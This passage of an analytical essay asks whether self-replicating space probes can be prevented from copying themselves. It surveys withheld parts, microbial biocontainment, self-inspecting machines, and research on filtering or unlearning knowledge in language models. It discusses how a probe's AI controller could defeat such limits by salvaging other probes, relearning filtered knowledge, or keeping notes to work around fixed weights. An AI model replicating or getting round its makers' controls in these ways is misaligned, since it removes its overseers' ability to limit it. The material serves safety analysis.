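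His argument helps the makers choose what to withhold. Motors, induction coils, vacuum tubes and core memory all need insulated wire, and nearly every route to refined metal needs lined furnaces. Withholding either would therefore rule out more substitutes than withholding chips. *Ceramics* (2025) supports him to some extent, since it finds that researchers have given little thought to how to make ceramics from lunar material. But a probe also needs wire and furnaces for ordinary repairs and mining. Without them, it could not copy itself, but it might not be able to do its job either.

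### Using fewer parts, and taking them from other probes

A controller that can't replace a part might still make more copies by using fewer of the part in each one. Suppose each probe normally has four computers, three of them backups, and the original leaves home with forty spares. Including the original's own four, there are 44 computers, enough for eleven probes with four each or 44 probes with one each. Probes with one computer would be less reliable, but they could still replicate while the stock lasted. The makers must therefore base the limit on the fewest parts a probe needs to work, which may be far below the number in their design. They would also have to count the chips in cameras, radios and instruments if a controller could run on those.

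Parts could also come from other probes. Salvage within a single lineage only moves parts from one machine to another, but if the makers send several missions to the same planetary system, one controller could dismantle the rest for parts. The limit would then depend on everything the makers had ever sent there, including simple probes that can't copy themselves.

Work on probes has mentioned salvage only briefly. Ellery and Eiben bring it up because an evolving population would waste material unless it salvaged its dead members. Ellery considers an ecology in which some probes prey on others, and argues that error-correcting codes would keep probes from evolving into predators. The codes wouldn't stop a controller from deciding to take another probe's computers, because that decision requires no mutation.

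### Microbes that depend on an artificial nutrient

No one has tested withholding on a self-copying machine, but biologists have tested something similar on microbes. They make engineered microbes dependent on a nutrient the microbes can't produce, so that any that escape the laboratory or factory will die. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* traces the method to the earliest days of gene cloning, when biologists disabled several genes in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

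Making a microbe depend on a natural nutrient is a weak way to contain it. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* points out that the nutrient and the genes for making it often occur in the environment. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* adds that other microbes may also supply the nutrient. A probe's makers would face the same problems if they withheld an element that the controller could mine or a component that it could take from another probe.

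In 2015 two groups, one led by Rovner and the other by Mandell and Lajoie, created *E. coli* strains that depend on amino acids not found in nature. Both used a spare codon, one of the three-letter words that make up genes. Most codons stand for one of the amino acids that make up proteins, and three mark the end of a protein. According to *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, the rarest end marker, UAG, occurs just over 300 times in *E. coli*. Biologists replaced every UAG with a different end marker, which freed it for another use, and then gave the cell the machinery to read it as a synthetic amino acid.

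Rovner and colleagues inserted the reassigned codon into essential genes, so the cell could not complete those proteins without the synthetic amino acid. In one strain they altered three genes, which *Genetic Code Expansion* identifies as *murG*, *dnaA* and *serS*. The cell needs them to build its wall, start copying its DNA and make proteins. The strain grew well when supplied with the amino acid. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* reports that the group detected no cells able to grow without it during a week on solid medium or 20 days in liquid.

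Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues went further and redesigned the proteins themselves. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* describes how they used software to find places in the cores of six essential proteins that they could reshape around a bulky synthetic amino acid. If a mutation put an ordinary amino acid there instead, the core would presumably fit together badly and the protein would fail.

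An escape rate too low to detect isn't necessarily zero. If none of a billion tested cells escapes, the true rate is probably below about three in a billion, and showing that it is lower requires testing more cells. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a maximum of one escape per 100 million cells, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*.

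Other designs have had mixed results. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a strain that carries a poison and can make the antidote only with a synthetic amino acid. Hoffmann and Cai (2024), in *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, tagged yeast proteins so that they are unstable without the hormone estradiol. They tried this on 775 essential genes and found three particularly suitable. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports 18 strains that can each make one essential protein only when the drug theophylline is present.

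| Design | Escapes per 100 million cells |
|---|---|
| Poison and antidote | 1,400 (per 100 million cell divisions) |
| Theophylline, 18 strains | 180 to 2,900, mostly at the limit of detection |
| Estradiol, best gene | fewer than 50 |
| Estradiol, same gene after trimming | fewer than 1 |

For the theophylline strains, the true rates may be lower than the experiment could measure.

Combining several dependencies should make escape much rarer. If two of them each fail in one cell per million, for unrelated reasons, both fail in only one per trillion. But a single change can sometimes weaken several at once. *Xenobiology for the Biocontainment of Synthetic Organisms* reports that in yeast that needs a synthetic amino acid, a major escape route was the loss of a surveillance system that destroys faulty genetic messages. Without it, the cell can presumably get some use out of messages it would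 normally destroy, whichever gene they come from.

All of these rates measure resistance to blind mutation, which usually changes a gene by only a letter or two at a time. If escape takes six separate changes and the first five bring no benefit, a cell is very unlikely to acquire all six. But a biologist could free the Mandell strain deliberately by putting back the working versions of all six genes, which ordinary *E. coli* still has. Genetic engineers have already reversed a much older dependence. Trolle, McBee and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting essential amino acid biosynthesis in mammalian cells*, restored the production of an amino acid that mammals normally have to get from food.

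The microbe experiments are therefore encouraging about accidents. A garbled instruction is very unlikely to give a probe a chip factory, and a lineage with ten spare kits makes at most ten copies, far fewer than the billions of cells in a flask of bacteria. But the escape rates can't be used to predict whether a controller could deliberately replace the missing part, because it can plan many changes together and test them before relying on them. Unlike a biologist, it would have no unrestricted version to copy, but it could examine its own working parts.

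## Can a probe that repairs itself be kept ignorant of its own design?

Erasing a machine's stored description of itself doesn't always prevent it from reproducing. Von Neumann's machine copies itself from such a description, but Laing (1977), in *Automation self-reference*, designed an abstract machine that starts without one, obtains it by inspecting itself, and then reproduces. Laing's machine was a counterexample to a conjecture of von Neumann's.

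Some people had thought that a machine could never describe itself completely, because the part that does the inspecting cannot inspect itself. The chapter *Theoretical Background* records this objection and answers that a machine could divide the inspection among several parts. Laing's machine avoids the problem by building a separate inspector, which examines the whole of the original machine. The original then removes the inspector.

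### How Laing's machine copies itself

Laing's machines are chains of simple, molecule-like parts. As Freitas and Merkle describe them, two chains can slide along each other, and the part at the point of contact can read or change the part it touches. New parts come from the surroundings and join the ends of the chains.

In one of his schemes, the machine has four sections:

- a tool-builder, which can make only one fixed set of tools
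- a general constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies
- a destroyer, which removes things
- an optional section, which can hold any other equipment.

Freitas and Merkle set out its reproduction in seven steps:

1. The tool-builder makes four temporary tools: an analyzer, an inferrer, a second general constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyzer identifies every part of the original machine. The inferrer uses the results to direct the temporary constructor, which builds an emitter.
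3. The emitter produces a description of the original machine.
4. The temporary destroyer removes the emitter.
5. The original destroyer removes the four temporary tools.
6. The original constructor follows the description and builds a new machine with the same four sections.
7. The original destroyer removes the description.

The process ends with two identical machines and no description. The only information stored in the original machine at the start was the routine for making the tools. The offspring has this routine too, because the analyzer read the tool-builder along with everything else. A controller with cameras, measuring instruments and general engineering knowledge would already have what the tool-builder provides, so it could try to redraw the missing plans of Freitas's seed by examining the seed.

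In another of Laing's schemes, which Freitas and Merkle call inferential reverse engineering, a built-in section of the machine copies everything except itself. The machine reads this incomplete copy, infers the missing section without reading it directly, and builds it.

Copying by inspection reproduces the parent as it is, including any improvements and any damage. Freitas and Merkle cite Peter Silcox's warning that a random fault might disable the controls on replication, and that every later generation would then inherit the fault. They recommend spreading these controls across the machine, so that a copy without them would not work.

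### What inspection can reveal

Freitas and Merkle point out that Laing assumed a machine can identify every kind of component and reach its whole structure without taking itself apart. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy if the parts are large and labelled. *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* (Suthakorn and Chirikjian, 2006) describes two devices that copy an electronic circuit by inspecting it, built by engineering students at Johns Hopkins University in 2003. Every component carries a black-and-white code. In one device, a reading head moves along the circuit and sends each code into the circuit itself, which opens the feeder that holds the matching component. The components slide down a ramp and line up as a copy. The process stops when the parts run out or the head reaches the end of its track.

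Suthakorn and Chirikjian found this approach more robust and less complicated than von Neumann's, which another group of students tried. But the circuit doesn't copy the reading head, ramp or feeders, or make any components. Suthakorn and Chirikjian compare it to a deer, which can reproduce without reproducing the forest.

A real probe would be harder to inspect. Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, could not see how sensors would reach the inside of a machine built from vast numbers of molecular parts, since most of its structure is internal. A probe's chips pose a similar problem, because the controller would have to cut one open to see how it is built. It could sacrifice one if it had plenty of spares.

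A machine may also change while something is reading it. Taylor explains in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that von Neumann preferred a stored description partly for this reason, because a description stays still while a working machine is "live and reactive". Laing's schemes include a way around this problem, in which one machine reads an inactive one and the two can then exchange roles. A probe with backup computers could do the same by switching off one computer while another examined it.

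Manufacturing is the more serious limit. In Laing's model, a machine makes a part with a single operation that changes the state of a blank. Making a chip takes hundreds of operations, and the finished chip doesn't contain a list of them. A controller could map the chip's layers and identify its materials, but it would still have to work out the temperatures, the gases and the order of the steps. The same is true of some metals. Two pieces of steel with identical ingredients can differ greatly in hardness because one cooled faster. Their internal grain gives clues about how they cooled, but the controller would need experiments to turn those clues into a reliable process.

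Von Neumann drew a similar distinction. According to Taylor, he thought a machine's instructions should list the steps for building it rather than describe its pieces and how they fit together. Biologists compare the steps to a recipe and the description to a blueprint, which is what the controller gets from inspection.

Some parts can be made from a blueprint alone, and a sample can replace the blueprint when the part is a simple casting. Freitas and Merkle describe Gregory Chirikjian's plan for a lunar factory that needs an electromagnetic launcher too heavy to ship from Earth. The factory would bring a few sample components, make moulds from them, and cast thousands of copies in metal. A probe that can inspect itself could likewise learn the designs of the brackets, gears and frames it carries, so withholding those designs is nearly pointless. Withholding a process skill is much more robust,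 provided the probe can survive without it.

### The argument from repair

A probe's makers can't simply prevent it from examining itself, because a probe that couldn't inspect its own parts would have trouble finding faults. *Theoretical Background* notes that von Neumann's checkerboard machines are very poor at repairing themselves or one another because they can't read the state of a machine they encounter.

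Repair may also require the skills that the makers want to withhold:

- A probe on a long voyage must repair itself.
- To repair itself, it must make replacement parts.
- A probe that can make all its parts can make a second set and assemble another probe.

If all three claims are true, any probe that can survive a long voyage can also replicate. Writers on probes have made parts of this argument. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) suggests that probes that need a lot of self-repair may well be able to go on to replicate themselves. In Borgue and Hein's design, the replication module might also repair the probe's other modules, which they call desirable for interstellar exploration.

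The need for repair is the easiest of the three claims to defend. Nicholson and Forgan cite a 2013 model by Cartin in which component failures can thwart a fixed fleet sent only to the nearest stars, and adding more probes doesn't completely solve the problem. In automata theory, *Kinematic and tessellation models of self repair* similarly concludes that when all of an abstract machine's parts are liable to errors, the longest-lived machine of any given class must contain a repair mechanism. However, this mechanism could be a robotic arm and a box of spares rather than a factory.

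### How many spares would it take?

Suppose each part of a 70 kg probe lasts 100 years on average and is equally likely to fail in any year, however old it is. Over a 1,000-year voyage, the probe will need to replace each part 1,000/100 = 10 times on average. If it makes no parts on board, it must carry about 10 × 70 = 700 kg of spares.

Ten failures per part is only an average. If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a part with ten spares has about a 42 percent chance of needing an eleventh. If the probe has 100 different parts and needs all of them to work, it would have to carry 24 spares of each, about 1.7 tonnes in all, for a 99 percent chance of completing the voyage.

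These extra spares increase the number of copies the probe could make, just as extra kits packed to offset ageing would. On a typical voyage, even the most failure-prone of the 100 parts would use up only 18 or 19 of its 24 spares. The probe would then arrive with five or six complete sets of spare parts, which the controller could assemble into more probes without manufacturing anything.

The mass of the spares depends heavily on speed. The table applies the same assumptions to a trip to Alpha Centauri. The table's slowest speed is the maximum for powered flight in Nicholson and Forgan's simulations.

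| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Voyage in years | Replacements per part | Average mass of spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 44 | 0.4 | 31 kg |
| 1 percent | 437 | 4.4 | 306 kg |
| 0.003 percent | 146,000 | 1,460 | 102 tonnes |

A fast probe could therefore carry all the spares it was likely to need, while a very slow one would almost have to make its own. The weakest assumption is the single lifetime of 100 years for every part, since a metal strut should last much longer than a computer. If only the imported parts in Borgue and Hein's probe wore out, a 1,000-year voyage would need about ten kits of them on average. Those kits would be enough for ten copies of the probe if the controller used them for building instead of repairs.

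### Ways to need fewer new parts

The probe could run several copies of a part at once so that the others take over when one fails, but the benefit is limited because all the copies age while they run. If each copy lasts 100 years on average, ten running side by side would last an average of 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) years, or about 293 years, until the final failure. An average of 1,000 years would take more than 12,000 copies, or only ten in total if the spares stay switched off and do not age.

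Dormancy could help in the same way. A probe has little to do between the stars, so it could shut down nearly everything. If parts failed at a tenth of their normal rate while dormant, the 1,000-year voyage would need about 70 kg of spares on average instead of 700 kg. The one-tenth rate is only an illustration, since no one has tested a spacecraft for that long. But the ageing processes Marinko describes continue in equipment that is switched off, and some equipment must stay on to keep time and restart the rest.

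Some repairs don't need a new part. Heating a chip can undo some radiation damage, a robotic arm can resolder a cracked joint, and software can restore corrupted memory from a backup or stop using a failed section of a processor. These repairs require the controller to know what a healthy part looks like, but not how to make one.

Replacing whole modules requires even less knowledge. If a radio fails, the controller can unplug it and fit another without knowing what is inside. The probe may therefore survive for centuries without knowing how to make radios, but each replacement uses up part of a fixed stock of spares.

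### Does making spares mean making probes?

If its stock of spare parts isn't enough, the probe has to make its own replacements. By the time it has replaced every part once, it has made a complete set, which it could have assembled into a second probe instead. But the set may not include the machines that made the parts, so this doesn't settle the question.

Foresight's blog post *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary factories that build things from tiny standard blocks. One makes the blocks from acetylene gas and then assembles them. The other is supplied with ready-made blocks and only assembles them. The assembly-only factory could probably copy itself, because it could consist entirely of blocks. The more capable factory could make the assembly-only one, but to copy itself it would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery, because its block-making equipment is not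 made of blocks. That figure is a rough guess, but the example illustrates that a machine can make every part of its products without being able to make its own parts.

A probe could have a workshop that makes all the parts that wear out in the radio, the pumps and the cameras, but not the workshop's own parts. To keep the workshop usable, the makers could have the probe carry spare parts for it, or switch it on only when something breaks. If the workshop runs for one year in every hundred and wears out only while running, a 1,000-year voyage uses up ten years of its life.

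The longer the mission lasts, the less this helps. Eventually the workshop's own parts wear out, and the probe needs tools to make its tools, and more tools to make those, which is the same problem that makes closure so hard to reach. A probe that had to last indefinitely would need a way to replace every part, and the third claim would then be hard to dispute. If the mission had a fixed length, the probe could stop somewhere along this chain of tools, and its makers could withhold the know-how for the rest.

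A slow workshop delays copying but doesn't prevent it. A workshop that only just keeps up with wear makes 70 kg of parts per century, the mass of one probe, and repairs use up all of it. If it makes 10 percent more, it has 7 kg left over each century and could accumulate enough for a copy in 1,000 years. The makers could try to leave no surplus, but they would have to allow some margin for runs of bad luck. The controller could also create a surplus by shutting down equipment so that it wore out more slowly.

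Some equipment is useful for building a probe but not for repairing it. This might include a large furnace for casting the frame, or a rig that holds an engine in line while robots assemble it. The makers could keep such equipment at home, along with the skill to use it. These look like the best things to withhold, because the probe can repair itself without them. But withholding them prevents replication only if the controller can't find a substitute, such as welding a frame from small pieces that the workshop can make.

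Friedman (1996), in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, points out that cannibalism could sustain a population of machines but not make it grow. Repair also needs much less than growth, because most of the machine is still there.

The argument from repair is convincing for a probe that must maintain itself indefinitely with materials it finds, but not for one with a limited mission. If a part wears out, the makers can't withhold the skill to make it unless they send enough spares, and the probe may be able to use those spares to build copies of itself. But they can withhold the skill to make any part that will outlast the mission, or any tool that repairs don't require.

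### Sending the instructions from home

Another approach is to keep the knowledge at home and send it when the probe needs it. Ralph Merkle took this approach in his broadcast architecture for microscopic machines that build things from individual atoms. One large computer holds all the plans and sends simple instructions to many tiny constructors. Freitas and Merkle describe his 1992 version, in which the constructors are "gutless wonders" that can barely interpret a command such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". They can copy themselves only while the computer guides every movement, because they have no plans of their own.

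Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. They call the architecture "inherently safe" because the constructors can't work on their own, and say this is clearest when the computer is large and under direct human control. An experimental scheme called exponential assembly withholds parts as well as instructions. Tiny robotic arms build more arms, repeatedly doubling their number, but Freitas and Merkle note that the arms depend on an outside supply of parts, power and control signals.

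Withholding replication know-how could work over short distances. The 1980 NASA study considered a lunar factory that would receive the information for replication from Earth. Friedman proposed that engineers on Earth keep the "genetic" information for self-replicating machines and broadcast it to the machines, though he limited the idea to the Solar System.

An instruction would take almost four and a half years to reach a probe at Alpha Centauri. If the makers sent one step at a time and waited to hear that it had worked, a copy that took 1,000 steps would need about 8,700 years. Sending all the instructions in one continuous message would be faster. Freitas's full description of 9 trillion bits would take about 104 days to transmit at a million bits per second, or 285 years at a thousand bits per second. But then no one at home could respond to an unexpected ore or a cracked mould, so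 the probe would need an intelligent controller.

The main weakness of broadcasting instructions to a probe is that an intelligent controller could record them. Merkle's constructors are safe because they have almost no memory, but a controller that has received the instructions for one copy can reuse them for every later copy. Encryption might let only the constructors read the message, but the controller could watch them and record what they do.

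Broadcasting instructions lets the makers cut off supply sooner than sending physical kits does. If they change their minds, the last instruction arrives in less than five years, whereas the last kit could still be centuries away. However, an instruction can be reused, unlike a kit, so broadcasting gives the makers control over whether the first copy is made but little control over how many follow.

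If the controller served as Merkle's central computer, its constructors could not replicate uncontrollably on their own, which is the accident Merkle wanted to rule out. But this would not limit the controller, which would have all the plans.

### Factories that build explorers

The makers could instead divide the work between two kinds of machine, much like the factory ship and sterile probes that one of Marinko's readers proposed. In this version, a stationary factory would build explorers that could travel and collect data but not build anything. Freitas and Merkle recommend this division for nanotechnology on Earth, where a controlled factory could make medical devices that can't replicate. The devices would also be simpler, smaller and more efficient without the machinery for copying. Borgue and Hein's comparison with an ordinary probe suggests that the same would be true of probes.

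An explorer without a workshop is easy to keep from replicating. Its controller may know how to build another explorer, but has no means of building one. The explorer also needs few repairs, because a factory can replace it after a short life, but the risk of replication then moves to the factory.

On Earth, the owners and the law can limit the factory. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, argue that a relatively large, self-contained and centrally controlled factory would avoid the dangers of tiny manufacturing systems that run out of control. Eric Drexler had made self-copying molecular assemblers famous in the 1980s, but he and Phoenix developed the case in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), arguing that even very productive nanotechnology does not need autonomous replicators. A factory could make the parts of another factory without being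 able to move around, live off natural resources or evolve. They concluded that governments could and should ban anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, since industry would lose little.

Phoenix and Drexler's argument doesn't transfer easily to interstellar probes. A factory on Earth can receive purified chemicals through a pipe, but a factory at another star has to travel there and mine its own material. Those are two of the abilities they wanted to leave out. The incentives also differ, because a manufacturer on Earth gains little from a machine that copies itself in the wild, while for a probe this ability is the whole attraction. A fully self-replicating probe would by design break the Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for molecular nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft. The guidelines state that replicators must not be able to replicate in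 a natural, uncontrolled environment.

Only its controller would supervise the factory at another star. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories keep using up the Earth's resources after a war because people can no longer tell them to stop. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. A fleet of probe factories could fail in the same way if each obeyed a local limit but could still build more factories.

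The makers would therefore have to ensure that the factory as a whole can't make another factory. Checking each machine separately isn't enough. In a nanofactory that Drexler designed in the early 1990s, no single device can copy itself, but Freitas and Merkle explain that together the devices can make every device in the factory, and so expand or duplicate it. The makers would have to find at least one necessary machine that none of the others, alone or together, could produce.

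A factory that can't copy itself might still make something that can. In Foresight's example, the factory that makes its own blocks can build the simpler factory, which can then copy itself for as long as it receives blocks. The number of simple factories could double quickly at first, but they would soon compete for blocks from the one machine that makes them. Their number could then grow only at a steady rate, and it would stop growing when that machine wore out.

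This suggests that the factory should have a short life. It could travel in a dormant state, start work on arrival, and run on its stock of spares for a century or so. At one explorer a year, it would produce about 100 explorers before it wore out, without needing the skill to replace its own machinery. However, exponential growth would be lost, since the makers would have to send a factory to every star they wanted to explore. They could leave the plans for a second factory out of its files, but its controller would still have had to learn a great deal of engineering before launch to keep the factory running for a century.

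## Can chosen knowledge be kept out of a trained AI?

A probe's makers can leave out a file of plans, but much of the controller's knowledge isn't stored in files. If the controller resembles today's large language models, it is a neural network that learned engineering from text. Its makers didn't enter the facts one by one, so they can't simply leave some out.

Training starts with random weights. Developers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, they adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A network that has captured something about steel predicts text about steel better, so knowledge builds up as a by-product. Developers usually follow this stage, called pretraining, with fine-tuning, a shorter round of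 training on selected text that might, for example, teach the model to answer questions. By then, the model's knowledge of steel is mixed up with the rest of its knowledge across billions of weights.

### Filtering and unlearning

In data filtering, developers remove chosen subjects from the text and then train a model from scratch on the rest. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on text about the subject, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up and are meant to leave everything else unchanged.

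Unlearning takes much less computing than training a new model, but it often seems to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which models relearned "forgotten" material from only a few examples. They add that even after successful unlearning, a model may rebuild the ability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. If developers remove one way of making a chemical, the model may find another, just as a controller might find a substitute for a missing part.

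A probe controller that has been put through unlearning may still carry the knowledge of how to replicate, even if its access to that knowledge is blocked. Filtering the knowledge out of the training data comes closer to withholding it, provided the filter catches enough.

### How well filtering works

The most detailed evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to keep the models from learning a body of biology that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

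The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two entries from a list of specialist terms. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A less strict version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, a small model that checked whether each one was really about the subject, and discarded about 5 percent. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

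It was hard to test whether filtering had kept the knowledge out. The standard test has four options per question, so guessing should score 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models treated with an unlearning method called circuit breaking. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

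O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models showed substantial resistance over 10,000 training steps (about 305 million tokens), whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that this is not much retraining in absolute terms. It was less than 0.06 percent of the original training text, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors.

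The models were also trained on unrelated text, a test that matters more for a probe that keeps learning as it travels. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained none of the filtered knowledge. A controller that updated its weights with centuries of asteroid surveys might recover unlearned knowledge without anyone intending it, but it would not gain filtered knowledge unless the surveys contained it.

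In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic report a smaller effect. They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data, and its score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss in other subjects at that level of filtering, but stricter filtering mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

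Chen and colleagues took the classifier that was best at sorting sample documents and added it as a second check, but the trained model then scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than with no filtering. They suspect that the samples, which an AI had written, differed too much from real training text. A probe's makers would therefore have to train a controller on the filtered text and test it, rather than rely on the filter's accuracy on samples.

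### Finer filters and active suppression

A filter that discards whole documents loses a lot of harmless text and still misses stray sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. After token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th.

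The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal in biology. They still produced medical words but rarely used them correctly, and one output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few samples that the filter misses.

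In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent. While training a model on filtered text, they took one step in reverse every 50 steps, using some of the medical documents the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text it took to undo each safeguard. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about a billion weights.

| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
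|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Even the best of these safeguards was undone by retraining on 0.01 percent as much text as the model saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million tokens of retraining, but that experiment tested whether the models knew facts. Glarou and Jaggi counted a safeguard as undone once the model could predict medical journal text as well as an unfiltered model. A model can presumably get better at this by picking up the journals' style and vocabulary, well before it knows much medicine.

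In all of these experiments, the people restoring the knowledge already had a collection of text on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting such text may become the main obstacle even on Earth, since the test and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. A controller at another star couldn't download a textbook on chip-making. If the makers also kept the subject out of the probe's library, the controller would have to write its own training text from its own experiments. This would make filtered knowledge harder to restore in a probe than in a model that anyone on Earth can download and retrain.

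### Piecing knowledge together from hints

A filter removes text that states a fact, but other text may still imply it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, picked up some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents that contained only the occasional French phrase.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can combine such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction from known cities to five hidden ones, with about 5,000 statements for each hidden city. The statements identified each hidden city only by a label, such as "City 50337", and every known city was at least 2,000 km away from it. Afterwards the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people ate there, without having the statements in its prompt or writing out its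 reasoning. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was after training on individual flips, or wrote down the rule behind a mathematical function after training only on examples of its inputs and outputs.

The models' inferences were unreliable, especially when a smaller model had to work out something complicated. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now far behind the strongest models, so the tests probably understate what a controller could do. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding to models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later. It also cites evidence that models can describe a behaviour they learned from examples without having trained on a description of it.

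This kind of inference would make knowledge of replication hard to filter out. A controller might read how a foundry works, how a robot arm is assembled and how a factory schedules its orders. None of these texts needs to mention a self-copying machine, but together they cover much of what replication requires.

However, the city experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to recognize it under another name. A controller that had never read about chip-making would have to discover the process for itself, which the experiment did not test. Scattered hints seem more likely to help a model connect two things it already knows than to teach it a manufacturing skill.

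### Supplying knowledge in the prompt

A model can also use knowledge that isn't in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question, while in the open-book version it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still read, even though filtering had removed biological knowledge.

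O'Brien and colleagues credit Shumailov and colleagues with the point that a model doesn't need to know harmful information to provide it. Shumailov and colleagues called the problem "ununlearning" in 2024, because knowledge that developers have removed can return through the text a model is given.

Circuit breaking did better here. It left models poor at using biological information even when the text they were given contained the answer, and it worked well in combination with filtering. But no safeguard held up when models were both trained further and given the relevant text. On a probe, circuit breaking would also interfere with maintenance, because a controller that couldn't make sense of text about furnaces would struggle with the repair manual for its own furnace.

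The open-book test was easy by design, since a reader with no expertise could find each answer in the abstract. It shows that a model can recover single facts from text in its context, but not that it could read about a process with hundreds of steps and then carry it out.

Even so, the makers would have to filter everything the controller might read, not just its training text, including repair manuals, drawings, supplier data sheets, messages from home and the files of any other probe it meets. A single thorough manual for a chip factory could undo years of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that commercial models could consult a restricted database only when serving trusted users. But a probe's controller could keep whatever it read there, just as it could keep instructions broadcast from home.

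### Fixing the weights

One safeguard for the lunar replicator takes a different approach and stops the machine from learning once it is in service. Ellery and Eiben would train its neural circuits in advance and leave out the extra circuitry that would let it adjust its own weights. This is the second layer of defence in their scheme, after error-correcting codes and before the cut-offs for salt and metals.

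The idea is sensible for very small circuits. The two-neuron steering circuit cannot record past events, and with fixed weights it should respond the same way every time it gets the same sensor readings.

But the replicator as a whole could still change its weights, even without a language model aboard, because it prints its circuits from a stored program. A controller that could rewrite this program could print a new circuit with different weights. Fixing the weights of each circuit would therefore do little unless the makers also protected the memory and the printer.

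Modern language models have a more basic way around the restriction. Their output depends on the text they are reading as well as on their weights, so they can use a new fact in that text even though their weights usually stay fixed during use. In the open-book test, for example, the filtered models answered questions that they had failed without the abstract, with no change to their weights.

Suppose a controller with fixed weights tries to make a furnace lining, and the lining cracks. The controller can record the mixture, temperature and result in a file, then read the file before its next attempt and change one ingredient. After a thousand attempts, the file might hold a reliable recipe. The controller's weights would be the same as at launch, but the probe as a whole would have learned to make furnace linings.

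A controller could also use tools to learn more. It could write a program that searches the results for patterns, or run a simulation to decide which mixture to try next. It could train a separate network on its measurements and consult it like an instrument. Cameras and sensors would supply information that no one on Earth ever had, so no one could have filtered it out beforehand.

Fixed weights would still slow the controller down. It can read only a limited amount at once, and it would have to look up what a trained specialist has already learned. Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of their training examples as text instead of training it on them, and it did worse on every task they compared. However, they didn't let it reason in writing, and a more capable model did better in their preliminary tests.

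A controller with fixed weights could still learn by keeping notes, so its makers would also have to deny it a lasting memory. But a controller that can't record which pump failed last century, or how it fixed the pump, can hardly keep a probe running for a thousand years. Ellery and Eiben consider letting machines learn within limits, for example by building some structure into the network beforehand, and conclude that "partial control is no control". They think partial control is even more dangerous than none, because it creates an illusion of safety. Fixing a controller's weights while letting it keep notes would be a good example of this.

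### What would the makers filter out?

None of these experiments tried to remove engineering knowledge, let alone the ability to replicate. They dealt with medicine, weapons and one part of biology, all much smaller bodies of knowledge than the industrial knowledge a replicator needs. Most of the models were tiny compared with anything that could run a probe. The tests mainly measured factual recall or text prediction, and none checked whether a filtered model could learn to operate a furnace.

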